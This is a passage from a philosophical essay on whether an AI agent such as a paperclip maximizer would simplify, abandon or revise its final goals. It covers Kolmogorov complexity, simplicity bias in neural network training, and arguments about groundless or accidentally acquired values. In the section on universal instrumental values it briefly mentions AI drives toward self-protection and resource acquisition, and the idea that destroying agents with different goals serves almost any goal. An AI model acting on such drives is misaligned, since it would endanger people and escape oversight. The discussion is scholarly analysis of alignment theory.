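A concern for strangers that stops at exactly one mile takes longer to describe than a concern for all strangers, and perhaps that is what is wrong with it. We judge theories this way. When two theories fit the evidence equally well, we prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, if nobody had ever checked a certain attic, the claim that gravity pulls on everything except the objects in it would fit the evidence as well as ordinary physics does, but we would reject it because nothing supports the exception.

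One could extend Occam's razor from theories to goals. If it is irrational to believe in an unexplained exception, it may be just as irrational to want one, and a reasonable agent would then prefer simpler goals for the same reason that it prefers simpler theories. This argument also counts against Chappell's moon agent, whose rule is general and has no exceptions, because the rule has to mention the moon and is therefore longer than "avoid pain". If a machine could measure simplicity, it could test its own goals this way without any opinion about what is worth wanting.

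### The length of a goal

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, one of three people who independently came up with it in the 1960s. It is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs a given description. For a language *L* and a description *x*,

K*_L_*(*x*) = the length of the shortest program in *L* that outputs *x*.

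The Kolmogorov complexity of a goal is the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of it. A row of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because writing it out in full is close to the shortest way to produce it. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every description, so an agent might keep finding shorter ways to write down its goal without knowing whether it had found the shortest.

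The choice of language affects the result, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages *A* and *B*, there is a constant *c* such that

|K*_A_*(*x*) − K*_B_*(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*.

This holds because one can write an interpreter in *A*, a program that runs anything written in *B*. Putting the interpreter in front of a program in *B* gives a program in *A* with the same output. Switching from *B* to *A* therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on *x*. An interpreter for *A* written in *B* gives the same kind of limit in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

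Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, warns that the constant can matter more than it seems to, although many people think this result makes Kolmogorov complexity fairly objective. For any two fixed languages, the constant becomes small relative to the length of the sequence as the sequence grows. But if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the languages, the difference between the complexities they assign to it "can be literally anything". Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone could design a language in which the thing they favor has the code "0" and its rivals have extremely long codes.

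Comparing two goals means comparing two particular descriptions, so the constant can change which one is shorter. Suppose *c* is 10,000 bits and one goal is 15,000 bits shorter than another in language *A*. In *B*, the first goal could be 10,000 bits longer than in *A* and the second 10,000 bits shorter, making the second goal simpler by 5,000 bits. The theorem guarantees the same ranking in both languages only if the gap is more than 2*c*.

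### Pain and tuespain

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about evidence in 1955. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet we expect the next one to be green. Whether "all emeralds are green" is a simpler theory than "all emeralds are grue" depends on which operations a language treats as basic, as Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. In some languages, an endless string of zeros has a shorter program than a string that switches to ones after a while, but in others its program is longer.

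The same thing can happen with goals. Take the stable version of Parfit's Tuesday man, who never minds Tuesday's pain. Suppose one language has the basic word "pain". Another instead has "tuespain" for pain on Tuesdays and "otherpain" for pain on any other day. Both have the words "avoid", "except", "on", "or" and "Tuesday".

| Goal | In the language with "pain" | In the language with "tuespain" and "otherpain" |
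|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concern | avoid pain (2 words) | avoid tuespain or otherpain (4 words) |
| Indifference to Tuesdays | avoid pain except Tuesday (4 words) | avoid otherpain (2 words) |

Ordinary concern is simpler in the first language, and indifference to Tuesdays is simpler in the second. This is consistent with the invariance theorem. Defining the two strange words in the first language takes ten words ("tuespain = pain on Tuesday, otherpain = pain except Tuesday", counting each equals sign as a word), and the dictionary in the other direction takes five. So changing languages never adds more than ten words to a goal. But the two goals differ in length by only two words, so a change within that limit can easily reverse which one is shorter.

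One could object that the second language is rigged, perhaps because its words depend on the calendar, which is only a convention. A speaker of that language could answer that "pain" is the rigged word, since it lumps together tuespain and otherpain. Armstrong and Mindermann describe what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem.

A better objection is that predicting how nerves respond or how animals behave requires the concept of pain and hardly ever requires tuespain. A language designed for science would have a short word for pain but not for tuespain. The Tuesday man could accept this and use that language for his science, but he still wouldn't have to care about Tuesday's pain. The best concepts for making predictions aren't obviously the right ones for deciding what to want.

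Some defenders of Kolmogorov complexity think the choice of language is a minor problem. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it matters only for short sequences, because predictions depend less on the language as data accumulates. An agent that starts from everything it already knows has a long sequence from the beginning. Neth replies that this is true of ideal predictors, which no computer could run, but that computable approximations of them don't always come to agree. Whoever is right about predictions, the argument doesn't carry over to goals, because "avoid otherpain", unlike a claim about the color of the next emerald, makes no prediction that could turn out to be false.

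### Paperclips and human values

Even if everyone agreed on a language, the measure would give an awkward result, because some goals that seem arbitrary have short descriptions. "Maximize paperclips" is very short. Petersen's questions about staples and tiny clips show that defining a paperclip takes some care, but a few pages would probably be enough. The Pebblesorters' goal is also short. A program can check whether a heap is correct by trying to divide the number of pebbles by each smaller number from 2 upward, which takes only a few lines.

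Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a full account of what humans value would be very long, partly because people often act against their own wishes and the account has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An accurate account would have to give the size of this bias in each case and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational or valuable also differ between cultures and individuals, and the same person may answer differently if the questions are reordered. Philosophers and others have looked for a simple formula for human values for thousands of years without success, which Armstrong and Mindermann treat as evidence, though not proof, that there isn't one.

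The argument is mostly qualitative, and it covers human wants and errors together, so some of the description's length comes from the errors. Still, human values alone seem very likely to need a much longer description than Clippy's goal. The difference may well be too large to reverse by switching between two ordinary programming languages, although one could still invent a language with a single symbol for everything humans care about.

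A utilitarian might reduce human values to one short principle, that there should be as much happiness as possible, but this leaves out a good deal of what people care about. The philosopher Michael Zhao discusses such theories in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*. Utilitarianism conflicts with many ordinary moral judgments, which draw on fairness, special obligations to particular people and several other ideas that nobody has been able to unify. Stating the principle fully also requires defining happiness, which is probably harder than defining a paperclip.

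If complexity makes a goal arbitrary, human values are far more arbitrary than the goal of making paperclips. A machine that only wanted to make paperclips would pass this test easily, but a kind one that cared about people in all their variety would have to change its goal. An agent that took the test seriously would therefore be more likely to move away from human values than toward them.

An agent that cared only about having a simple goal might not stop at paperclips, because the simplest utility function gives every outcome the same score, leaving the agent with no reason to do one thing rather than another. Simplicity also barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of a utility function adds almost nothing to its length, so "cause as much suffering as possible" is about as simple as "prevent as much suffering as possible". Such an agent would have almost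 no reason to prefer preventing suffering to causing it.

### Does Occam's razor apply to goals?

We judge theories by how well they fit the evidence as well as by their simplicity. The theory that nothing exists is very simple, but it doesn't fit the evidence. We use Occam's razor to choose between theories that fit the evidence about equally well, or to decide how much fit to give up for a simpler theory. To apply the razor to goals, we would need some counterpart to evidence that goals could fit well or badly.

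Zhao takes one reason for trusting simpler explanations from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose two students hand in identical essays. They may have worked together or independently. The first explanation is simpler because it needs only one cause. It is also far more probable, since two people working separately would almost never write the same essay.

Zhao applies the same reasoning to morality. Suppose there are 10 kinds of act that might be wrong. If each is wrong or permissible for its own reason, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts. If one of 10 possible features explains all the verdicts, there are at most 10 combinations. Suppose the actual verdicts fit both explanations, and that each explanation makes all of its combinations equally likely. The probability of the actual verdicts is then about 1 in 1,000 on the first explanation and at least 1 in 10 on the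 second. This favors the second, simpler explanation by a factor of about 100, so we should accept it unless we already thought the first was more than about 100 times as likely.

Both arguments treat simplicity as a guide to the truth. There is a fact about whether the students worked together, and the moral argument assumes that there are also moral facts that our judgments can get right or wrong. Zhao concludes that people who believe in moral truths have a reason to look for simple moral theories, and that people who don't may have none. Even believers can reasonably prefer a complicated theory if it fits ordinary judgments they are very confident in.

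The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in an essay on why people who reject objective moral truth should do moral philosophy. Statisticians avoid drawing a wiggly curve through every data point because a simpler curve is usually a better guide to the truth. For values, Carlsmith asks, "Why would we import map-making norms into a domain with no territory?" If there is no further truth for a person's values to match, they can describe those values with as wiggly a curve as they like without getting anything wrong.

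Clippy's goal is not a belief that paperclips are valuable, so Occam's razor doesn't apply to it. The razor would apply to an agent whose final goal was to promote whatever is truly valuable and who believed that this was paperclips. If that agent found a simpler or better-supported theory of value, it might stop making paperclips, but it would be correcting a belief, and its final goal would stay the same.

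Some exceptions in a goal do seem bad whether or not there are any moral truths. Zhao discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's example of a slaveholder who believes that the duty to help someone being whipped depends on the victim's skin color. Kagan rejects what he calls dangling distinctions, those that no more general principle explains. But most people accept some of them, such as the distinction between killing a person and letting a person die, and don't feel that these need an explanation. Zhao suspects that a general ban on dangling distinctions already assumes that a simpler morality is better. The slaveholder's principle doesn't seem to be wrong because of its length, since "Help nobody" is shorter and hardly better.

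An agent could value simplicity for its own sake. Carlsmith considers people who want their values to be systematic just as other people want to collect stamps. He finds this hard to take seriously as a reason for giving up anything important, because the wish would have to compete with everything else the person cares about, including suffering and death. If Clippy had this wish, it would be a second-order preference, so it would probably lead only to a small change in Clippy's goal, such as dropping an exception or two.

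### Saving effort

An agent might also simplify its goal because a complicated one takes more resources to use. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that deletes a rarely used part of its utility function to save storage. Suppose again that Clippy wants paperclips of every color except blue. It expects to make 1,000,000 non-blue paperclips if it keeps the exception and 990,000 if it drops it. But if dropping the exception also let it stop checking colors, and this freed enough resources to make another 30,000 non-blue paperclips, the total would be 1,020,000. By Gandhi's rule, Clippy would then have a motive to drop the exception.

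Even then, it might do better to keep its goal and check only one paperclip in a thousand. People do something similar. As Zhao points out, utilitarianism is easy to state but very hard to apply, since comparing the consequences of many possible acts can take an enormous amount of calculation. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have therefore advised people to follow simpler rules in daily life, which saves effort without giving up the final goal.

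The example also shows that a short goal can take a lot of computing time. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. A machine designed to save computing time might use a long table of ready-made answers instead of a short formula that takes a week to work out.

The parts of a goal that take the most effort to follow aren't necessarily the arbitrary ones. An exception for Tuesdays takes almost no effort, because the agent only has to check the calendar. Fairness can take a lot, since the agent may have to find out what thousands of people need and what they have already received. An agent that simplified its goal to save effort might well drop fairness and keep the exception for Tuesdays, even though the exception is more arbitrary.

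### Guessing what the goal is

Simplicity has a more legitimate role when an agent isn't sure what its goal is. Suppose a household robot's final goal is to give its owner what he wants. It has seen him avoid pain on Sunday and Monday, and has to guess how he feels about pain on Tuesday. It can reasonably guess that he will still want to avoid it, because "he dislikes pain" is a simpler hypothesis than "he dislikes pain except on Tuesdays". Occam's razor applies here as it does to other beliefs, because there is a fact about what he wants. If he turns out not to dislike pain on Tuesdays, the robot should accept the more complicated hypothesis and act on it, for example by booking his operation for a Tuesday.

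Simplicity alone won't get the robot very far, however. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person has a reward function *R*, which says what they want, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behavior. The robot sees only the behavior, which is *p*(*R*), and has to work out both parts. Even if it could predict everything the owner will ever do, at least three absurd explanations would still fit:

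- He wants nothing at all, and just happens to behave this way.
- He is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, including losing his keys.
- He is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that in any reasonable language these explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behavior. A sensible account of his wants and mistakes is probably longer. For any account of what he wants, another fits his behavior equally well and is almost as simple, but on it he wants the opposite and makes exactly the mistakes that lead him to act the same way. They conclude that the robot needs some assumptions about people that it can't learn by watching them.

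An agent that is unsure of its goal may change its mind about what to pursue, and may favor simpler answers when it does. But it is trying to find out what its goal is, not criticizing the goal for being complicated. Clippy already knows its goal, so it has nothing to guess.

### What training favors

Most modern AI systems are trained neural networks. Many settings of a network's internal numbers, called weights, fit the training examples equally well but produce different behavior on new ones. Research suggests that training tends to favor the settings that produce simpler behavior.

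In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Mingard and colleagues studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. They chose the weights at random and looked at which functions came up. Sterkenburg explains that the probability of a function *f* roughly followed

2^(−K̃(*f*)),

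where K̃ is an estimate of complexity based on a common method of compressing files. Each extra bit of complexity halves the probability, so a function that is 10 bits simpler than another is about 1,000 times as likely to come up. This bias is there before any training. Mingard and colleagues suggest that it helps networks to do well on new examples if the patterns in real data are simple too.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small during training by itself gives the network a strong bias toward simple functions, meaning those with short programs.

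It is less clear how far this explains the success of neural networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys the main explanations and finds that they all rely on a preference for simpler models. It also finds that nobody has proved that this kind of simplicity makes a model do well on new examples. The paper describes research suggesting that the bias in one standard type of network is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Sterkenburg adds that every practical learning method has biases that help with some problems and hurt with others. He sees no reason to treat the bias in neural networks as a universal standard of simplicity.

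If these findings extend to goals, a machine might end up with a simpler goal than its developers intended. Ngo's value systematization could have the same effect. The simpler goal wouldn't necessarily be anything like making paperclips. *Orthogonality Thesis* and similar writing sometimes warn about a superintelligence with a randomly chosen utility function, which would be very unlikely to contain anything as complicated as human values. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects that developers don't choose goals at random, because most training material comes from people and reflects human concerns. A bias toward simplicity would act on that material and could preserve much of it while losing some of the detail.

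This bias can cause a machine to have a simpler goal, but it isn't a reason for having that goal. An old photocopier may drop the faint lines in a drawing, which makes the copy simpler, but that doesn't mean the artist should have left them out. Suppose developers try to train a machine to want paperclips of every color except blue, and it ends up wanting blue ones too because the simpler goal was easier to learn. Finding out why it has this goal wouldn't give the machine a motive to restore the exception. If training had preserved the exception, the machine wouldn't gain a motive to make blue paperclips by learning that training usually removes such exceptions.

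## Is a goal arbitrary because nothing justifies it, or because its origin was an accident?

A goal is groundless if it has no further reason behind it, and its origin is accidental if a different history would have produced a different goal. A machine might trace its taste for blue paperclips to a quirk of its training. One critic might say this should worry the machine, because slightly different training would have made it want something else. Another might say the training hardly matters, because the machine has no reason for its goal however it got it. People can express either complaint by saying "you only want that because of how someone made you".

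It may well be that nothing justifies the wish to avoid pain, since most people can't give a reason for minding it. But the origin of that wish is hardly an accident, because animals that didn't mind injury would rarely have lived long enough to breed. By contrast, a student who walks into the wrong lecture hall and hears a talk about malaria may spend her life fighting the disease. Her goal began by accident, but she can give good reasons for it.

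### Where the reasons run out

Hubin thinks that every basic desire is as groundless as Scarlet's wish for a saucer of mud. We can explain the wish to avoid pain by traits of body and mind that almost all humans share, but that explanation isn't a reason for having it. Hubin says we can examine a basic desire's causes, content and consequences, but not the reasons for it, because there are none.

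This is almost true by definition if only another desire can support a desire. Parfit would reject that condition, since he thinks that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it. A desire's history doesn't settle whether it is basic. Hubin imagines someone who has turned on a faucet for a cool drink so often that she now wants to turn on faucets for its own sake. She first wanted to do this as a means to a drink, but her desire no longer depends on wanting one.

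If Clippy's goal is groundless, so that it has no reason to want paperclips, it also seems to have no reason to build a paperclip factory. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless some principle directs us to adopt certain ends. On this view, we have reason to take the means only if we have reason to pursue the end.

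Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, replies that ends can supply reasons even if there are no reasons for the ends themselves. He compares this with a debate about law. A parking fine may be valid because a local bylaw allows it, and the bylaw because a statute gives the council its powers. This chain can't go on forever, so a legal system needs a most basic rule. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that this rule had to be valid too, but could only say that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart answered that the basic rule defines what counts as valid in that system, so it is neither valid nor invalid, and people simply accept it. Hart compared it to the bar in Paris that served as the standard for the meter. It made no sense to check whether that bar was a meter long, because its length defined the meter.

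In the same way, Hubin says, an agent's ultimate ends are brute facts about its psychology, neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. An action is rationally advisable if it has the right relation to those facts. On this view, "rationally advisable" means less than many people would like. Saying that Clippy has a reason to build a factory means only that the factory would best promote Clippy's ends, and nobody else has to approve. Hubin says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense.

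The 2001 paper also responds to Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios for no purpose. Hubin agrees that a mere disposition to turn on radios gives the man no reason to do it. People may be disposed to fall asleep in department meetings or to get tongue-tied in front of celebrities, but they don't value doing either. Valuing something might require more than a disposition, such as regret at missing a chance to bring it about. Hubin suspects that Quinn would say even this isn't enough, in which case Quinn was really asking for reasons behind the ends, as Korsgaard does.

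If Hubin is right, Clippy's goal is groundless, but so is every alternative. If Clippy switched to promoting human welfare, creating beauty or counting sand, it would still want something for no further reason. The groundlessness of its goal therefore gives Clippy no reason to replace it, just as rust gives a driver no reason to replace her car if every other car on the market rusts equally fast.

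An agent can still have a reason to drop a final goal. Hubin's example is Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. Achieving it would take so much effort that she would achieve nothing else, and as long as she wants it, she keeps spending time on it even though she knows it is hopeless. If she could stop wanting it, she would do better at achieving her other ends. That is her reason to give it up, and the ends she would keep are just as groundless. Clippy has no reason of this kind, because it has no other ends that making paperclips could interfere with.

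### Giving up everything

An agent might respond to the fact that nothing justifies its goals by giving them all up. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Invisible Frameworks* (2008), one reader predicted that a sentient, self-improving AI would rapidly arrive at "something like zero-goal" because it would see by introspection that its goals were arbitrary. The reader appealed to Buddhist meditation, which can stop people from being slaves to their goals. Another reader answered that an AI that forgets what it was for is normally broken, and asked why anyone would want to build one, though people often build broken machines unintentionally.

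People who meditate to loosen their desires usually want something from it, such as peace of mind or an end to suffering. Clippy, as usually described, doesn't suffer from wanting paperclips. To give up all its goals because they are groundless, it would need to have, and care about, a standard that counts groundlessness against a goal.

Suppose Clippy does want to have as few groundless goals as possible, and considers each one as bad as losing *w* paperclips. It has no further reason for this wish, so the wish is also a groundless goal. Clippy expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips if it keeps its old goal, 1,000 if it promotes human welfare instead, and none if it does neither.

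| Option | Groundless goals left | Score by Clippy's present standard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal and the wish | 2 | 1,000,000 − 2*w* |
| Swap paperclips for human welfare and keep the wish | 2 | 1,000 − 2*w* |
| Drop the paperclip goal and keep the wish | 1 | −*w* |
| Keep the paperclip goal and drop the wish | 1 | 1,000,000 − *w* |
| Drop everything | 0 | 0 |

Swapping paperclips for human welfare is always 999,000 worse than keeping both goals. Dropping everything is best only if *w* is more than 1,000,000, which means that Clippy minds having a single groundless goal more than it wants all the paperclips it will ever make. For any smaller *w*, its best move is to delete the wish and go on making paperclips. Clippy has a motive to delete this wish because, unlike its wish for a tidier goal, this one counts against itself. If the wish didn't apply to itself, Clippy would gain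 nothing by deleting it, but would still keep making paperclips unless *w* were more than 1,000,000.

Such a wish may still be necessary under nihilism. *Practical Nihilism* discusses Korsgaard's argument that nobody can accept only means-ends reasoning. They must accept either a more ambitious view of practical reason or no practical reasons at all. Korsgaard thinks we already know that the second option is unavailable, but the paper argues that it is available. A machine that accepted no practical reasons would see no reason either to make paperclips or to stop, and Clippy, like Quinn's man with the radios, doesn't need a reason to carry on.

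### Stepping back from one's own life

Humans sometimes step back and see their aims as groundless, and most carry on. Nagel described this experience in his essay *The Absurd*, which David Velleman examines in *Life Absurd? Don't Be Ridiculous*. Nagel says that someone with a headache needs no further reason to take an aspirin, but can also ask why they should take any trouble over their own comfort. They have no answer but take the aspirin anyway. Nagel finds life absurd because we take it seriously while being able to see everything we are serious about as arbitrary. He imagines a mouse that becomes self-aware and has to go back to its frantic little life with doubts it can't answer, but also "full of purposes that he was unable to abandon".

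Nagel is very sympathetic to the charge of arbitrariness, but he says that seeing its force doesn't disengage us from our lives. He also replies to people who despair because nothing they do will matter in a million years. By the same reasoning, he argues, nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now won't matter then. Velleman thinks this argument is too quick, because some facts connect the present with the future. For example, he would be thrilled to learn that people would still be reading his essay in a million years.

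Velleman also doubts that our aims are arbitrary. A choice can lack a justification because we can't show that it meets a standard it has to meet, which leaves it open to doubt, or because there is no standard for it to meet. If someone asks you to pick a number from one to ten, you have no basis for choosing seven, but you can't be wrong either. Velleman suspects that Nagel is troubled by how peculiar human life looks from outside, as one of countless possible forms of life. This should bother only people who hoped not to be peculiar, perhaps because they believe there is one right way for every creature to live. Velleman has no such hope and says that being David Velleman is enough for him, and Clippy could be content with being Clippy in the same way.

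Still, people care about their goals in a way they don't care about a number they picked. Someone who picked seven will happily change it to four, but parents don't feel that way about their children. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) discusses what he calls volitional necessities, things that we cannot help caring about. For Frankfurt, love and other such necessities give us our ends. *Book Review: The Importance of What We Care About*, which summarizes his earlier essays, explains that people under such a necessity don't usually feel that something has overcome their will. Unlike an alcoholic who can't put down the bottle, a mother who can't bring herself to abandon her child doesn't want to be able to.

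If Frankfurt is right, people can't choose their deepest concerns again from scratch. By Gandhi's rule, a mother who could edit her own mind would still leave her love for her child alone, even if she had just become convinced that it has no further reason behind it. A machine with full access to its own code would likewise leave its final goal alone. Unlike Clippy, many people also care about whether they care about the right things, as the book review recommends, and that concern sometimes leads them to change.

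### Heads for paperclips

Someone who accepts that nothing justifies a final goal may still be uneasy that the goal came about by chance. Suppose an engineer has to give a new machine, Clippy, the goal of making either paperclips or staples. She doesn't mind which, so she tosses a coin, and it lands on paperclips. Years later, Clippy finds her note about the coin toss.

Compare Anna, who is sure that one mountain is higher than another. She then learns that a hypnotist tossed a coin to decide which of the two she would think was higher. How much her having the belief supports it depends on how much more likely she was to have it if it was true:

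odds that it is true = prior odds × P(she believes it | it is true) / P(she believes it | it is false).

If Anna had taken the belief from an atlas that is right about such things 95 percent of the time, the fraction would be 0.95/0.05 = 19, and starting from even odds, she could be 95 percent confident. But the coin was equally likely to give her this belief whether or not it was true, so the fraction is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The odds stay even, so she should stop being sure and look at a map.

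Clippy can't do the same calculation for its goal, because wanting paperclips is not a claim that could be true or false. Learning about the coin doesn't change how many paperclips each option would lead to. Clippy knows that if the coin had landed tails, it would now be defending staples just as firmly, but that is no reason for an agent that wants paperclips to make staples. An agent that wanted to be fair to the machine it might have been could split its time between paperclips and staples, but Clippy doesn't want that.

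A belief is supposed to track a fact, and its origin counts against it if that origin had nothing to do with the fact. The trouble with Anna's belief is this kind of origin, not the role of chance. A student who tosses a coin to decide between chemistry and history may believe in the periodic table only because the coin landed heads. Her belief is fine, because her teachers and experiments would have led her to believe something else if the periodic table were wrong. A skilled liar, on the other hand, leaves nothing to chance, but anyone who finds out that a belief came from him should drop it or check it.

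A goal is open to the same criticism only if the agent took it to track something. A machine whose final goal is to make whatever an office needs might make paperclips because the manager ordered them, then learn that the manager decided by tossing a coin. The order is no longer evidence of what the office needs, so the machine should ask, though its final goal hasn't changed.

Many human goals involve beliefs, which may be why learning where a goal came from can be so upsetting. A man who learns that his parents tossed a coin to decide which football team he would support will probably laugh and keep supporting it. If they had chosen his religion that way, he might be badly shaken, because his religion includes claims about the world. But a woman who learns that her adoption agency matched children with parents by drawing lots won't love her daughter any less.

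The news could also destroy a goal without being a reason against it. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a desire is irrational if it wouldn't survive repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts. If Clippy's desire for paperclips faded whenever it thought hard about the coin, the desire would fail Brandt's test. Hubin objects that a desire's rationality depends on whether it should survive the facts, not whether it would. A squeamish man might lose his taste for tripe if he kept picturing where it comes from, but that is no reason for him not to order it while he still wants it. In an unusual brain, picturing facts vividly might even set off a chemical reaction that wiped out every desire, but that wouldn't make the desires irrational.

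Brandt argued that people should care about his test because most of them prefer desires that pass it, and desires that fail it tend to make them worse off. But he admitted that this wouldn't persuade someone who had no interest in being happy or in avoiding inner conflict. A machine might have a quirk that made it lose any goal whose history it thought about for long enough. Like the hedonistic agent, it would lose good goals along with silly ones.

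### Evolution and the coin

Realists about value do think their deepest values track facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that this puts them in much the same position as Anna. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. For example, parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't. Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the facts about value.

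Realists, who think that facts about value don't depend on our attitudes, can say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to those facts. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might still get there, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. Realists can instead say that evolution favored people who could recognize the facts about value. Street thinks this is poor science, because caring about one's children leads to more descendants whether or not there is any fact that one ought to care about them.

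Street argues that antirealists can accept all the nonrational causes of our values, because on their view what is valuable ultimately depends on what we value. The evolutionary origin of our values then casts doubt only on the belief that they match an independent standard, and Street doesn't conclude that people should give them up. A person who loves their children and has no theory about it can learn that evolution shaped this love and keep loving them as before.

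Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering both possibilities for a claim such as "pain is usually bad". If it is true, evolution has pushed us toward the truth by making us believe it. If it is false, our values are badly mistaken, but realists can accept that. Skarsaune concludes that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. Anna could likewise reason that the hypnotist either led her to the truth or didn't, but she would still need to check a map. A realist might answer that values are different because we can check them only against our other value judgments, which evolution also shaped.

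The dilemma would apply to Clippy only if it made paperclips because it believed they had objective worth. The engineer's note should then make it less confident in that belief. But Clippy wouldn't learn from the note what is worth pursuing instead. It would have no better reason to pursue staples, since they would have been its goal if the same coin had landed the other way, and Street's problem applies to human values too. Clippy would need some independent way of finding out what has objective worth, if anything does.

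### Values that every agent needs

If every agent, whatever its history, had to pursue a certain goal, nobody could call the goal an accident, and its universality might even be the reason for it. In 2008 a blogger called Roko proposed adopting as final goals what he called universal instrumental values, which were supposedly things an agent has to do before it can achieve anything else. His suggestions included creativity. Readers compared the idea to the basic drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expected in almost any advanced AI, such as the drives to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources.

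In *Invisible Frameworks*, Yudkowsky replies that no action is useful to every possible mind. For any button, there could be a mind whose only goal is not to press it. A large majority of minds might press a button that gave them free energy, but what counts as a majority depends on how much weight one gives each possible mind. He also thinks the proposal ignores what instrumental values are for. Driving helps people buy chocolate, get to dinner parties and even manufacture more cars, and every intelligent agent will find travel useful. Someone who therefore made travel a final goal would drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suggests that Roko overlooked cases like this because he thought only of values that appeal to humans.

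Yudkowsky adds that the proposal counts the same benefit twice. Suppose a bar of chocolate is worth 10 to you and the drive to the shop is worth −12, so you stay at home. If you give driving a value of 5 for its own sake, the trip is worth 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 and you go, though by your old standard you lose 2 each time. Similarly, Clippy already wants steel because steel can become paperclips. If it also wanted steel for its own sake, it would sometimes hoard steel that it could have made into paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason not to make the change.

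Several readers doubted that the list of universal values would be very attractive, or even universal. A commenter, Marcello, pointed out that destroying every agent with different goals would seem to be useful for almost any goal. Another replied that war uses so many resources that agents usually have better things to do. On Roko's blog, someone called Carl imagined one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Each would like agents of its own kind to become more capable, but would rather have fewer capabilities in the world if that served its goal better. Roko answered that he had meant each agent considered by itself. Another reader objected that even then the values hold only for some goals in some conditions. They may be useless to an agent that cares about mathematical truths, and an agent with a goal about itself may dislike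 them. For instance, an agent whose final goal is to own nothing would not want to acquire resources.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that Roko's values are groundless too. "How many agents find this useful?" has an objective answer once we decide how to weight possible minds and how to sort their actions into types, but so do "Is 91 prime?" and "How much health is there in this region?" Roko could easily ask the Pebblesorters why anyone should care about primes, but it didn't occur to him to ask the same about universality. Clippy wouldn't care whether a value is universal, and it could agree with Roko about which things most agents find useful without wanting any of them for their own sake. Yudkowsky traces the appeal of universality to an evolved human instinct that makes us feel a good argument should persuade anyone. So a preference for universal values may also have an accidental origin.

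In the comments, Roko protested that this set the standard for objectivity too high. If a moral theory has to persuade every possible machine, a machine that answers "I disagree" to everything is enough to refute it. He thought features of reality could make certain values special whether or not everyone accepted them. Persuading everyone does seem too much to ask of a true theory, but Roko still had to explain why an agent that didn't care about those features would adopt the values they singled out. After long thought, he conceded that finding universality compelling is itself a preference that one could in principle reject. He thought the idea of an objectively canonical set of values could probably be saved, "but quite frankly, who cares?"

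## If some ends are objectively worth pursuing, would an intelligent agent drop the others?

Moral realists care whether one set of values is objectively correct. If one is, and it gives no value to making paperclips, then Clippy's goal lacks objective worth. A superintelligence might discover this much as it discovers facts about prime numbers, and it might then want something better.

### The argument from moral realism

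The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023) that if moral realism is true, a mind vastly cleverer than any human would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. If it was really rational, it would then start pursuing pleasure. He compares Clippy with Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and thinks both are missing something that a better reasoner would see.

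He expects a superintelligence to find moral truths because it would be good at reasoning in general. A machine able to take over the world would know calculus and know that no bachelor is married, though it couldn't learn either by examining physical objects. He sees no reason it would master those subjects and fail at ethics. When people say they can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer, he answers that they can also imagine a brilliant reasoner who is right about everything except evolution. A few clever creationists come close, but we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

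A machine that came to value pleasure might value only its own. To answer this objection, Bentham's Bulldog relies on Parfit's claim that the line between oneself and others is arbitrary, and he thinks a perfect reasoner would see that. He grants that this is controversial. He doesn't think even a selfish machine would be a disaster, because the world would at least contain a great deal of pleasure.

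He is about 85 percent confident in moral realism but gives the orthogonality thesis close to a 50 percent chance of being true, so he is far from sure that the argument works. If realism is his only reason to doubt the thesis, he must think the rest of the argument has about a 59 percent chance of holding when realism is true, since 0.85 × 0.59 is roughly 0.5.

The argument combines three claims, and a person could accept any one of them without the others.

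1. Some ends are objectively worth pursuing and others aren't.
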